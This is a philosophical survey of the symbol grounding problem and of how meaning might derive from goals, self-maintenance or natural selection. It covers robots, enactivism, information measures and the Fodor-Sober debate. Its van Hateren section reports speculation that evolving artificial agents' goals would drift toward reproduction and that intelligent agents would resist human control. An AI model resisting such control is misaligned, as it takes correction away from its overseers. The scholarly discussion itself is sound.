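In *Spread Mind and Causal Theories of Content* (2014), the philosopher Krystyna Bielecka criticized Riccardo Manzotti's work for treating a representation's content as nothing more than the thing it refers to. In 2015 she argued that the symbols in Taddeo and Floridi's robots can't misrepresent anything.

Suppose FOTOC's wheels slip on a patch of oil while its motors run as they would in a left turn. The robot stays where it is, but Machine 1 enters its left-turn state and Machine 2 produces K. If K means the state, K is correct, because the robot is in that state. If K means whatever causes the state, its meaning includes slipping on oil, just as Joan's belief about cats came to include small foxes. The robot has not made a mistake on either interpretation.

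Bielecka also considers the relation between symbols and states too loose, because it depends on how finely each machine can distinguish things. If Machine 2 became less precise, K would correspond to more states and its meaning would broaden, but K would still never be wrong.

She also criticizes the notion of action. Taddeo and Floridi use the word both for what Machine 1 does and for what it takes in from its surroundings, so detecting a dark place counts as an action. They also say that an action can ground a symbol even if the robot performs it incorrectly, but it is hard to say what makes a turn incorrect without mentioning what the robot was supposed to do. Defining an action as any movement would make turning left no different from being pushed left, while requiring a purpose would mean that the theory assumes purposes from the start.

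Finally, Bielecka objects that the grounded symbols are useless to the robot. In teleosemantic terms, K has a producer but no consumer. Metaprogramming generally lets the upper level of a program affect the lower one, but Taddeo and Floridi don't describe any way for K to help FOTOC steer. If Machine 2 stopped storing symbols, the robot could move around the laboratory as before. A robot acts on a symbol only when it plays the guessing game, and Taddeo and Floridi insist that the grounding problem has been solved by then. Bielecka still considers their proposal one of the best-developed attempts at a solution.

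Selmer Bringsjord also rejects the solution in *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved* (2015). In *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems: No Sensorimotor Capacity Necessary* (1993), he had already disagreed with Harnad about the importance of bodies. If a mind can do without senses and movement, links between symbols and actions can't be the only source of meaning. They might still be one source, so this earlier claim does not by itself refute action-based semantics.

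### Where success enters the 2007 proposal

"Without prior goals" could mean that no designer intended a state to stand for anything, that the agent has no desires or aims of its own, or that nothing counts as going right or wrong. The dilemma concerns the third meaning, and standards for what counts as going right or wrong appear at several points in the 2007 proposal.

Machine 2 registers Machine 1's states only roughly. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that robots evolved this rough conversion, as bacteria did, and they say that the way FOTOC groups things depends on its "evolution and survival as an agent". If the grouping exists because it helped earlier robots, it has a selected-effect function and can go wrong. Such a function requires no designer or desires, but it introduces a standard for the grouping before the robot has any symbols. Taddeo and Floridi could avoid this standard by supposing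 that the first robots grouped their states by accident. The pairing with K would work just as well, but there would then be no more reason to say that K has a meaning than that a mark on a thermometer does.

Another standard appears when the robots learn to use their symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi describe learning of this kind as the way organisms learn "to achieve a goal", although a habit that grows out of a chance majority needs no standard. If that goal belongs to the robot, the robot has an aim of its own. Taddeo and Floridi also expect selection to favor robots with the "right" associations (their quotation marks). K and M are equally suitable for a left turn, so "right" can only mean that a robot uses a symbol consistently, or as other robots do, and in both cases some pairings count as better than others.

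Taddeo and Floridi also expect that new robots will eventually be selected for how well they respond to older robots that already use symbols. This resembles Billard and Dautenhahn's experiment with imitating robots, but it is less of a problem here because it concerns how meanings spread, not where the first ones come from.

The energy bonus is harder to defend. Taddeo and Floridi deny that selection in ELSA, the local selection algorithm, follows a "predefined parameter", but they also call the bonus "the selecting parameter". The programmer who sets the bonus in a simulation need not intend K to stand for turning, so the condition about designers is met on a narrow reading, but not if it also rules out a designer who decides that robots should have stable symbols. On either reading, the bonus makes some robots more successful than others.

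In nature nobody sets the bonus, so it is unclear what would reward stable symbols. Until robots communicate, K makes no difference to anything outside the robot, and the supply of food or sunlight can't depend on what Machine 2 has in its memory. A robot might save some energy by storing fewer symbols, but it would save more by storing none. Bielecka's complaint that the symbols are useless is therefore also a problem for the evolutionary story, because selection can't favor stable symbols until using them affects what robots do.

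In the guessing games, symbols do affect behavior, and survival is the standard. Taddeo and Floridi expect evolution to find the "right (i.e. fit for survival)" balance between general and specific meanings. This process needs no designer, but it clearly breaks the condition that nothing counts as going right or wrong. It may also break the condition about aims. Taddeo and Floridi refer to "fundamental biases" that most agents share and mention the "famous three fs" of biology, an allusion to basic drives such as feeding. Such drives are aims in a broad sense and resemble the ones that counted against Kismet.

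### Whether energy is a purpose

Taddeo and Floridi could reject the dilemma's first premise and say that a symbol can have meaning without a right and a wrong use. They already accept that their semantics does not involve truth. K would then mean turning in the way that smoke means fire. But smoke means fire without belonging to any agent, and the states of an ordinary computer already indicate which keys someone has pressed. If this kind of meaning were enough, ordinary computers would already have solved Harnad's problem.

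A better defense is that an energy bonus is a fact about the environment and not a meaning, so it doesn't breach the Z condition as written. Some places get more sunlight than others, and a robot that finds them will last longer whether or not anyone cares. Taddeo and Floridi say that their robots "just adapt to whatever bias is present in their environment". Since Müller thinks that plants have goals without meanings, goals should in principle be able to come first and meanings develop from them.

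This answers the charge that any goal breaches the Z condition, but Taddeo and Floridi would have to reconsider some of their verdicts on other proposals. They would still be right to reject Kismet's lessons, as they did in their 2005 review, because the trainer already knew what "green" meant. But the programmer of Sun's agent supplied a goal and rewards, which are not obviously meanings, and the suggestion that such agents might evolve to direct themselves at objects looks much like the 2007 scenario.

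Taddeo and Floridi would also have to accept teleosemantics for every symbol that a robot can use wrongly. A robot that opens its mouth at the symbol for a predator makes a mistake because hiding helped earlier robots survive. Floridi denies in his book that action-based semantics presupposes any teleosemantics. His denial could still hold for the first pairing of a state with a symbol, but that pairing can't be right or wrong.

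The dilemma therefore refutes the claim that symbols can acquire a right and a wrong use without any standard of success. It does not show that the standard must come from a designer or from the robot's desires. But the defense depends on the assumption that survival counts as success for a robot and is not merely something that happens to it. If that assumption is false, a robot that opens its mouth at the wrong symbol has not made a mistake, even if it dies as a result.

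## Purpose from self-maintenance instead of selection, 2000 to 2018

Several accounts published between 2000 and 2018 hold that survival counts as success for systems that continue to exist only because of what they do. These accounts share Müller's view that meaning requires goals, but they locate the goals in a system's present activity rather than in its ancestry or its designer.

### How a part gets a function from the whole

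A candle flame helps to keep itself alight. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning and vaporizes more wax, and the rising air draws in fresh oxygen. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) call this kind of loop organizational closure, meaning that a system's activity maintains some of the conditions it needs to continue. They argue that closure justifies two kinds of claim that otherwise seem suspicious in science. The first explains the burning partly by its effects, which is legitimate because the burning would stop without the heat it produces. The second says that the system is supposed to behave in a certain way, which is legitimate because the system would otherwise cease to exist.

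On this view, the parts of a flame still have no functions, because they all contribute to one and the same pattern. Mossio and colleagues hold that a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

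A heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body keeps the heart alive, and the body also produces lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different work. Oxygen is just as necessary, but the body doesn't produce it, so it is useful without having a function. A heart that can no longer pump fails only the first, and Mossio and colleagues count this as a dysfunction.

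The organizational account keeps Wright's idea that hearts are there because they pump blood, but applies it within a single life, in which pumping blood helps keep the body alive and the body maintains the heart. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function almost at once. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, their wings would still have the function of flying on the selected-effect theory, but would have lost it on the organizational account. Mossio and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their account, because selected-effect functions give no information about what a trait contributes now.

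Reproduction is harder for Mossio and colleagues to explain. Pacific salmon die soon after spawning, so a salmon's eggs do nothing to maintain the salmon. Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive traits have no function for the individual, and suggest that these traits help to maintain a larger system that includes many generations. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to these cases. But self-maintenance across many generations looks much like the history of selection that the account was meant to replace.

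### Goals of the agent's own

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of what living things do to sustain themselves, apply a similar idea to robots. Ezequiel Di Paolo has defended it since the early 2000s, and Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke defended it in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). An organism stops existing if it goes too long without taking in energy and repairing itself, while a robot continues to exist even when it does nothing. The light-seeking robot that sat in the sun until its battery died would work again with a new battery, but a mouse that has starved to death can't be revived.

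Enactivists conclude that an agent has goals of its own only if its existence depends on what it does. A bacterium that swims toward sugar needs food to survive, whereas a laboratory robot that drives toward a lamp continues to exist whether or not it gets there. On this view, sensors and motors are not enough for meaning. Froese and Ziemke would also require an artificial agent to produce and sustain itself as a distinct system, and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to what keeps it going. This offers an answer to Müller's question about whose success is at stake, but no robot of the time met these requirements.

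### Robots with swapped sensors

Swapping the two sensors of the light-seeking robot would make it turn away from lamps permanently, because its wiring is fixed. People can adapt to comparable changes. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (Santos, Husbands and Froese, 2010) mentions a 1962 experiment in which a person adapted to spectacles that distorted his vision. Di Paolo reproduced a minimal version of this experiment with simulated robots in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000).

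The design draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who thought that organisms adapt by changing themselves whenever some vital quantity leaves its safe range. In Di Paolo's robots, the quantity is the activity of each simulated nerve cell. While a cell's activity stays within set bounds, its connections stay as they are. When the activity goes out of bounds, the connections begin to change. Adding a switch to Hebb's rule shows the idea:

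Δw = η · p · x · y,

where p is zero as long as the receiving cell is within bounds.

Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce robots that could approach a long series of lights while keeping their cells within bounds. When he then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, they could no longer approach lights. In most cases this pushed cells out of bounds, and the connections started to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

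The robots received no signal that they were moving away from the light. The likely explanation is that evolution had favored robots whose cells were stable while they approached lights. When a robot fails to reach lights, its cells become unstable, and its connections keep changing until the cells are stable again. The new connections may not bring it to the light, since its cells might also stabilize while it sits in the dark. Di Paolo described the results as promising but preliminary.

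The experimenter specified the bounds, the learning rules and the score that governed evolution, and a cell that goes out of bounds doesn't damage the robot. By the enactivists' own test, then, the light-seeking robots have no goals of their own. But they differ from the foraging robots that evolved to signal with blue lights. A foraging robot's score never affected its network while it was foraging, whereas a cell that leaves its bounds changes how a light-seeking robot behaves from then on.

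This standard may apply to only part of what the robot does. In a later model based on this one, Santos and colleagues found that a system that has already adapted to several conditions need not lose its internal stability to switch between the corresponding ways of behaving. Leaving the bounds may therefore help to explain how a robot finds a new way of behaving, but not how it switches between those it already has.

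### Measuring the information a system needs

Unlike Mossio and colleagues and the enactivists, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to calculate which of a system's states are meaningful and how much meaning they carry. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, they count the information a system carries about its surroundings as semantic only if the system needs it to go on existing.

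Their test is to scramble the correlation between a system and its environment and see whether the system becomes less likely to survive. Suppose birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to another bird's part of the forest, its memories would be as detailed as before but would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would starve within the year. The memories therefore carried semantic information. Moving rocks between fields doesn't change how many crumble in a year, so any correlations between rocks and their fields carry no semantic information for the rocks.

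More exactly, let p(x, y) be the probability that the system is in state x while the environment is in state y. Full scrambling replaces this with p(x)p(y), so each state is as common as before but the two are independent. The viability function V measures how far the system still exists at some later time. The value of the information is the difference that scrambling makes:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

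Kolchinsky and Wolpert set V equal to −S, where S is the system's entropy, a measure in bits of how widely its probability is spread over its possible states. They chose this measure because the atoms of a bacterium, for example, can form vastly more dead arrangements than living ones, which means that a system that could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead.

For example, suppose a robot has time to reach only one of two charging stations. Exactly one station works, each is equally likely to be the one, and the robot remembers which it is. Ignoring its position and memory, a working robot can be in one state and a ruined robot in any of 2¹⁰⁰. With its memory intact, the robot always survives, so its entropy is 0. If its memory is scrambled, it survives half the time. Its entropy is then 1 bit for whether it survives, plus half of 100 bits for the many ways of being ruined,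 or 51 bits in total. A second robot has the same memory but always drives to the station it doesn't remember as working.

| Robot | Entropy with memory intact | Entropy after scrambling | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the station it remembers | 0 bits | 51 bits | +51 bits |
| Drives to the other station | 100 bits | 51 bits | −49 bits |

If the robot's memory also held 1,000 bits about the wallpaper, we could scramble those without affecting its survival. The amount of semantic information is the smallest correlation that leaves viability unchanged, here 1 bit out of 1,001. This resembles the teleosemantic explanation of why a beaver's slap is about danger and not about logs, except that the test depends on what happens next instead of what happened to earlier beavers.

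Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a similar agent in a row of five places, with food in one of them. The agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat food that is at most one place away, so which of the three middle places holds the food doesn't affect its survival. It only needs to distinguish between the left end, the middle and the right end, which takes about 1.37 bits. The information raised the agent's viability by 22.1 bits. In a version of the agent that moved away from food, it lowered viability by 13.7 bits.

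Here too a person sets the standard. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, and the scientist also chooses the timescale, the starting probabilities and the boundary between system and environment. They reply that their function applies to any physical system, that continued existence is nearly always necessary for achieving anything else, and that it may be possible to derive the function from the system's own dynamics. The second point is not enough, because an agent may need to exist to achieve its goals without existence being one of them.

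### An organism's estimate of its own fitness

*How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) makes reproduction central again. It defines fitness as an organism's expected rate of reproduction at a given moment, which falls when food is scarce and reaches zero at death. In van Hateren's theory, organisms contain an estimate of their own fitness, spread throughout their physiology, and this estimate controls how much they change at random.

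The organism changes little when the estimate is high, because things are going well, and makes larger random changes to its behavior or structure when the estimate is low. If the variance of the changes were 1 divided by the estimate, the typical size of a change would be 0.5 for an estimate of 4 and 2 for an estimate of 0.25. Most large changes make matters worse, but an organism that happens on a good variant becomes stable again and can leave enough descendants to make up for the many failures. Van Hateren reports that the mechanism works in evolutionary simulations, both across generations and within lifetimes.

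The estimate is supposed to be the first state that is about anything, and it is about the organism's actual fitness. Its components are about the things that affect fitness, such as danger. The estimate can be wrong because it omits something important, gives it the wrong weight, or includes something irrelevant, as when an animal treats a harmless noise as a sign of danger. Animals that communicate can then come to use similar components, much as Steels's agents came to agree on words.

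Although actual fitness doesn't control the estimate directly, van Hateren argues that the estimate refers to fitness because organisms with poor estimates would have lost out in earlier natural selection. That makes the theory closer to teleosemantics than to the organizational account, since the estimate has the selected-effect function of matching fitness. The theory adds to teleosemantics a goal inside the organism, which is to keep the estimate high.

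An artificial agent built this way would have to reproduce by itself, collect its own materials and energy, and be able to evolve indefinitely. If engineers succeeded, van Hateren expects that the agents would sometimes multiply into a plague and compete with people for resources. He therefore considers whether engineers could instead give agents a goal that suits people, such as moving quickly. Each agent would estimate its own speed and change more at random when the estimate was low.

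He sees two difficulties. First, speed has little to do with how fast the agents reproduce, so the estimate would no longer correspond to what determines which agents survive, and it would lose its aboutness. Second, the goal is part of an agent that evolves and learns. Agents whose goal drifted toward reproduction would leave more offspring, so the goal of speed would gradually become the goal of reproducing, and this would happen sooner in more intelligent agents. Engineers might try to shield the goal from change, but he doubts they could, and a shielded goal would still have no connection with fitness.

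Both difficulties depend on the agents controlling their own reproduction. If people copied only the fast robots, speed would determine fitness, and an estimate of speed would also be an estimate of fitness. Van Hateren allows for such control by humans and compares it to raising livestock, but he thinks that agents intelligent enough to reason with symbols would resist it and that imposing it would be unethical. His doubt is therefore about agents that are both autonomous and permanently committed to a human purpose, and leaves open whether less autonomous agents could have meaningful states.

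### Flames and storms

An obvious objection to these accounts is that too many things maintain themselves. Mossio and colleagues deny that the parts of flames and hurricanes have functions, but their argument from closure to goals and norms doesn't use the third condition. If the argument works for animals, it also works for flames, which would mean that a flame that goes out has failed to do what it was supposed to do.

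The third condition may not exclude storms either. In many thunderstorms, rain cools the air, which sinks and spreads along the ground. This cold air pushes up the warm air ahead of it, and the rising air forms new storm clouds. The storm produces both the updraft and the spreading cold air, which are distinct structures that sustain it in different ways. The cold air therefore seems to meet the three conditions for having the function of lifting warm air, although hardly anyone would say it has that function.

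The measure based on scrambling does better, but only if we limit it to warm seas. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that if we moved hurricanes around the Caribbean in summer, they would last about as well for the next hour as if we had left them alone. Hurricanes need warm water but don't use information to find it. If we included the whole year, however, hurricanes would correlate with summer, and scrambling would put some of them over winter seas, where they would weaken. The measure would then assign them semantic information.

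The objection is less serious for a theory of content than it looks. Müller already allows that plants have goals without meanings, and a flame could have a goal in an equally minimal sense. But a flame has no separate state that tracks its surroundings and guides its behavior, so nothing in it could be wrong about anything.

### When survival is not at stake

A more damaging objection is that persistence may give no standard for error. A frog that swallows one pellet usually lives, so its continued existence doesn't show that anything went wrong. In 2005 Di Paolo himself argued that self-maintenance alone makes the difference between success and failure all or nothing, since a system either persists or doesn't. He added adaptivity, an organism's ability to detect that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act before it reaches them. With adaptivity, a hungry frog is doing worse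 than a well-fed one, although both are alive. But a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, even though one pellet hardly changes how hungry it is.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, as with the robot that drives to the wrong charger. But that robot's memory always correctly indicates which charger works. If content depends on how a state is used, one could say that the robot wrongly treats its memory as a sign that the other charger works. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, however, define a state's content by correlation, as the probabilities of the environment's states given that state, after scrambling everything irrelevant to survival. On that definition, the robot represents the chargers correctly but acts badly on that information.

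Ordinary mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose the first robot's memory is correct nine times in ten. The content of its "left" state is then that the left station has a 90 percent chance of working and the right one a 10 percent chance. This content still allows for the one time in ten when the right station works. This is the disjunction problem again, with probabilities in place of "or". Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a score for each pairing of a state with a situation. The score is about +0.85 bits when the memory matches the working station and −2.32 bits when it doesn't. A negative score could mark an individual mistake, but only as a departure from the usual correlation. Survival would only determine which correlations to consider.

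The organizational account might instead treat a false state as a dysfunction. Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, base malfunction on adaptive regulation, an organism's adjustment of its own workings. For example, nerves and hormones speed up the heart when a person runs. A heart that can't respond fails to do what the rest of the body currently requires, even if the person survives. A sensory state could similarly be called wrong when it leads the rest of the animal to adjust in a way that doesn't suit the animal's situation.

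This works only while the rest of the body still relies on the part. Mossio and colleagues note that blind people survive by organizing their lives differently, so that they no longer depend on their eyes. Under that new organization, the eyes have no function, so they can't be malfunctioning. To call them dysfunctional, Mossio and colleagues have to compare the person with other members of a class in which eyes contribute to survival. They define such classes by shared organization, but a blind person's organization has changed. Biologists would put the person in the class because of human ancestry, but then the standard for the eyes would come from history.

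## Whether evolutionary explanation can do without purpose, 2008 to 2026

If the standard for a blind person's eyes comes from human ancestry, it comes from natural selection, which preserved eyes because they helped earlier people to see. Teleosemantics bases functions on histories of this kind, so it requires that natural selection can produce functions without having a purpose of its own. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether selection can do this.

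Both sides of the debate over purpose in evolutionary explanation can quote Darwin. When the botanist Asa Gray praised him in 1874 for bringing teleology back into natural science, Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. The philosopher James Lennox argued in 1993 that Darwin was a teleologist, because he explained the presence of traits by the good they do. The biologist Michael Ghiselin replied a year later that only Darwin's language was teleological. They disagree largely about what to call an explanation that relies on a trait's useful effects but involves no designer.

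The term "natural selection" makes it easy to read purpose into evolution. Richard Lewontin complained in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that scientists' own metaphors mislead them, and "natural selection" was his main example. Darwin took the metaphor from breeders, who consciously choose which animals to mate, and he described selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation.

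### Two traits that always occur together

Jerry Fodor thought the problem went beyond the metaphor. His 2007 essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, in the London Review of Books, borrows an example that Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould had made famous in 1979. The domes of San Marco in Venice rest on arches, and where the arches meet there are spandrels, roughly triangular spaces that artists decorated. The arches can't be built without the spandrels, but the spandrels are a by-product because the architect's aim was to support the domes. Animals also have traits that occur together, but no architect designed them. Fodor said that no version of evolutionary theory he knew of could settle whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings.

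When animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, pumping and thumping both become more common, but biologists say that there was selection for pumping only, because the noise merely accompanied it. Fodor attacked this distinction in a 2008 paper, "Against Darwinism", and again in a 2010 book with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs their argument. Applied to hearts, it goes roughly as follows:

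1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, then pumping would have spread even without the noise, and the noise would not have spread without pumping.
2. Only a mind that chooses, or a law about which traits selection favors, could make such claims about unrealized cases true.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

The conclusion is that when two traits always occur together in a population, there is never selection for one but not the other. Fodor defended the fourth premise by arguing that whether a trait helps depends too much on circumstances. Being big is not better in general than being small, since the world is full of both big and small creatures. He compared the search for a theory of selection to the search for a theory of getting rich, which people do in many ways, including inheritance, luck and robbery.

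If the argument works, teleosemanticists lose their answer to Fodor's earlier puzzle about flies and small dark moving things.

### Causes and companions

Sober's best-known answer uses a child's toy that he first described in 1984. It contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. Disks with holes divide the inside into levels, and the holes are largest at the top. When you shake the toy, the red balls stay at the top, and all the green balls, and no others, fall to the bottom. They get there because they are small, not because they are green.

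In 2008 Fodor accepted that a toy like this sorts by one property and not the other, and explained this by the structure of the mechanism. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, asked why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same. In their 2010 book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini instead allow that one might equally say the toy sorts by color. As Sober points out, this contradicts their statement on the previous page that what the toy does to the balls is independent of their color.

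Their better objection is that the toy doesn't determine whether it selects for being big or for being small. A cook who sieves flour wants the small particles, while a prospector who pans for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees, and says he had simply stipulated that the game was to reach the bottom. He thinks natural selection requires no such stipulation, because it is always for traits that enhance survival and reproduction.

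This reply does not put reproduction in the place of the cook's purpose. Shaking the toy neither removes the red balls at the top nor multiplies the green ones. In a population, however, some variants leave more copies than others, so an explanation of why there are so many hearts today has to mention how hearts helped their owners reproduce, but it doesn't have to count reproduction as a success.

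Experiments can also separate a cause from what accompanies it. Sober suggests asking how animals would do if their hearts thumped without pumping, or pumped without thumping. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. In a letter to the London Review of Books, Tim Lewens proposed dyeing polar bears green. If the bears did just as well, this would be evidence that warm fur was selected for and whiteness was only a by-product.

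Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini did not object to such experiments. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher had read them as denying that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes success. In replies to critics written for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that denial preposterous. They argue that scientists can run experiments, whereas natural selection can only respond to correlations, which are the same for both traits.

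Godfrey-Smith's review of the book, *It Got Eaten*, answers this with the example of a single death. Suppose a gene gives an animal a conspicuous outer color and also colors an internal organ that nothing sees. A predator spots the animal and eats it. The outer color helped cause the death, but the inner color did not. The same can be true of a thousand animals, and then those with a less conspicuous outer color will leave more offspring. Selection does not also have to detect the difference between the colors. Godfrey-Smith notes that one can describe all these events without the word "selection", so the explanation does not depend on a hidden agent.

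Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that this makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then causing reproductive success can't explain why a trait was selected for, just as being a bachelor doesn't explain being unmarried. That is correct, but the theory's task is to explain why a trait became common. One explanation is that the trait helped its bearers reproduce and their offspring inherited it. This explanation is substantive, and in some cases it is false.

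The premise about laws is also doubtful. Sober cites Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a generation of 60 males and 40 females has 240 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 240/60 = 4 offspring each and the females 240/40 = 6. If mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren than parents who produce the same number of sons. There is then selection for producing daughters, as there would be in any population that meets these conditions and has more males than females.

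Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that laws of evolution would have to be impossibly complicated. The law of gravity includes only masses and distances, but a law about fitness would have to cover every kind of creature and environment. Fisher's model, however, does not refer to any species, though it covers only one kind of trait. Sober concedes that there is not much to say about what all cases of selection have in common, but he thinks a theory can consist of many models, each stating sufficient conditions for a certain kind of selection.

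Even if there were no such laws, traits would still have functions. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that polar bears are white partly because whiter bears sneaked up on their prey more often. They call this natural history and deny that it amounts to a theory. But a selected-effect function needs only a true history of why one trait persisted in one lineage, and Fodor's own examples rely on such histories. In a forty-year experiment, breeders selected silver foxes for tameness, and the foxes also developed floppy ears and short, curly tails. Fodor said that the tails did not enhance fitness and were merely linked to tameness. As Lewens pointed out, this is the distinction Fodor said evolutionary theory could not draw, and the idea of enhancing fitness does not refer to a designer's intentions.

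### What the replies leave undecided

The critics gave different answers about the polar bears. Simon Blackburn argued for camouflage, because mountain hares and ptarmigan change color with the seasons, and being white helps only where it matches the background. Lewens thought there was selection both for being white and for matching the environment. Dyeing the bears green would remove both properties, because a polar bear matches the snow by being white. Jerry Coyne and Kitcher said that nobody has to choose between the altered DNA, the proteins, the whiteness and the camouflage, because all of them contributed to the bears' success. Being born on a Thursday would not have contributed, even if every successful bear happened to be born on one.

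Coyne and Kitcher's answer is good enough for biology, but not for a theory that derives contents from functions, because it does not choose between properties that are links in one causal chain, like the speck and the food in the frog's case. Fodor's argument fails to refute the notion of "selection for", but this older difficulty remains.

No experiment could separate some other pairs of properties. Suppose a bird evolves to avoid prey with triangular markings. Every triangle has three straight sides and three angles, and nobody can make one with only the sides. The bird's history therefore gives no reason to say that its detector is for sides rather than angles. Yet a person can wonder whether a three-sided figure must have three angles, so people seem to make finer distinctions in thought than selection alone could produce.

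### Functions and their interpreters

John Searle, the author of the Chinese Room argument, reached a broader conclusion in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), where he held that all functions depend on observers. Hearts circulate blood whether or not anyone is watching, but according to Searle, when we call this their function we add that survival matters to us. If people believed that the most important thing was to glorify God with thumping noises, they would say that hearts are for thumping.

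Searle is right that function depends on people's values in artifacts such as Dennett's coin device, whose function changed when its owners did. But people's values have no effect on why hearts exist. Even if people valued hearts for their thumping, earlier hearts would still have spread because they pumped blood.

Searle anticipated this answer. He argued that if a function is only a cause with a certain history, a heart can't do its job well or badly. He added that colds would then have the function of spreading cold germs, since there would be no colds if they didn't spread them. Defenders can accept something close to this, because coughing may well have such a function for the virus and not for the patient. They can also account for malfunction, since on their view a trait malfunctions if it fails to do what helped earlier traits of its type spread. This definition leaves out the approval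 that the word "function" usually implies. Searle would have to show that a state can't be false without that approval, and his remarks about hearts don't show it.

Dennett was happy to speak of the reasons for which natural selection designed things, but denied that these reasons are any more definite than the best interpretation a biologist can give. The panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone that the animal uses to strip bamboo. At some point it came to be for gripping, but no fact about evolution determines the generation in which this happened. Dennett concluded that natural selection doesn't fix exactly what a state means, so theories of content can't use it to settle the question.

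Dennett's argument seems correct for borderline cases such as the thumb's early history. But gradual change doesn't make every case a matter of interpretation, just as we can tell a child from an adult without knowing the exact day the child became one. In his letter replying to Fodor, Dennett himself insists that arches really are selected for, and that the idea of a spandrel makes no sense otherwise. His argument therefore suggests that functions are somewhat indefinite, but not that biologists invent them.

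### Better wings

In a 2002 essay, "Neo-Teleology", Robert Cummins added to his 1975 case against Wright. He pointed out that competing variants usually have the same function. Suppose all the birds in a population have wings, and those whose wings produce slightly more lift leave more offspring. The worse wings are for flying too, so that function can't explain why the better ones spread. Selection explains why better wings replaced worse ones, but not why there are wings.

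Selection can't explain the first slight improvement in any trait, which arises by mutation before selection can act on it. Sober has argued that selection also can't explain why a particular organism has the traits it does rather than others. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, contends that Bence Nanay's prominent criticism of this view fails. Neither limit affects functions if a trait's function depends on why that type of trait persists in a population.

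Karen Neander argued in reply to Sober that selection also helps to explain how complex traits originate, because each improvement that spreads changes what the next mutation can build on. Suppose a trait requires mutation A and then mutation B, each mutation occurs in one birth in a million, and the population has a million births per generation. An animal with both mutations will appear about once in a million generations if only one animal per generation has A, but about once per generation if selection has spread A to every animal. The filter picture of selection, which *From Toys to Games* sets out to overcome, leaves out this effect because nothing in Sober's toy makes new balls.

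Selection also keeps existing traits in working order. Mutations that damage wings keep occurring, and the birds that carry them leave fewer offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the selected-effect theory, by Paul Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith, on which only recent selection of this kind determines a trait's function. By this standard, an emu's small wings are no longer for flying, although its ancestors' wings were. Peter Schwartz suggests that a trait keeps its function during any period when no harmful variants arise, if it is still useful. With this addition, the theory relies partly on present benefits, as the account by Mossio and colleagues does.

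### Laws that favor an outcome

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that purpose is part of nature. Nagel is an atheist and didn't propose a designer. He thought that physics and natural selection make the appearance of consciousness and reason look like a fluke, and that an adequate theory should make it unsurprising. He therefore suggested that there may be teleological laws. Where the ordinary laws of physics leave several next steps possible, a teleological law would make some more probable because they lead toward a certain outcome, such as life or minds.

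Sober replied in a 2012 review that a remarkable event need not have been probable. A person's parents might easily never have met, but we don't need a law that favored their meeting to explain it. Nagel's laws would also be testable, because some chemical or genetic changes would have to happen more often than physics predicts. Nagel presented the idea as speculation and didn't identify any such changes.

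Such laws would be of little use to a theory of content in any case. A general tendency toward minds would not determine whether a particular state is about a predator or a shadow. That would still depend on the state's history of use or on something else about the animal.

### When an organism counts as an agent

Biologists often say that an animal is trying to attract a mate or protect its young. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha asks when this way of speaking is justified. He is much more suspicious of talk that treats natural selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who picks the best design. Selection need not make a population fitter on average, because what is best for an individual often depends on what the others do.

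An organism, by contrast, can have what Okasha calls unity of purpose. Its traits have evolved to contribute to a single goal, roughly that of leaving as many descendants as possible. A bird's eyes, wings and nest building all serve that goal, so it makes sense to predict the bird's behavior by asking what would best achieve it.

Whether an organism has this unity is an empirical matter, and some organisms lack it. Some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to about 90 percent of his offspring instead of the usual half, but two copies often kill a mouse or leave a male sterile. The t-haplotype spreads at the expense of the rest of the genome, so the mouse's genes do not all serve a single goal.

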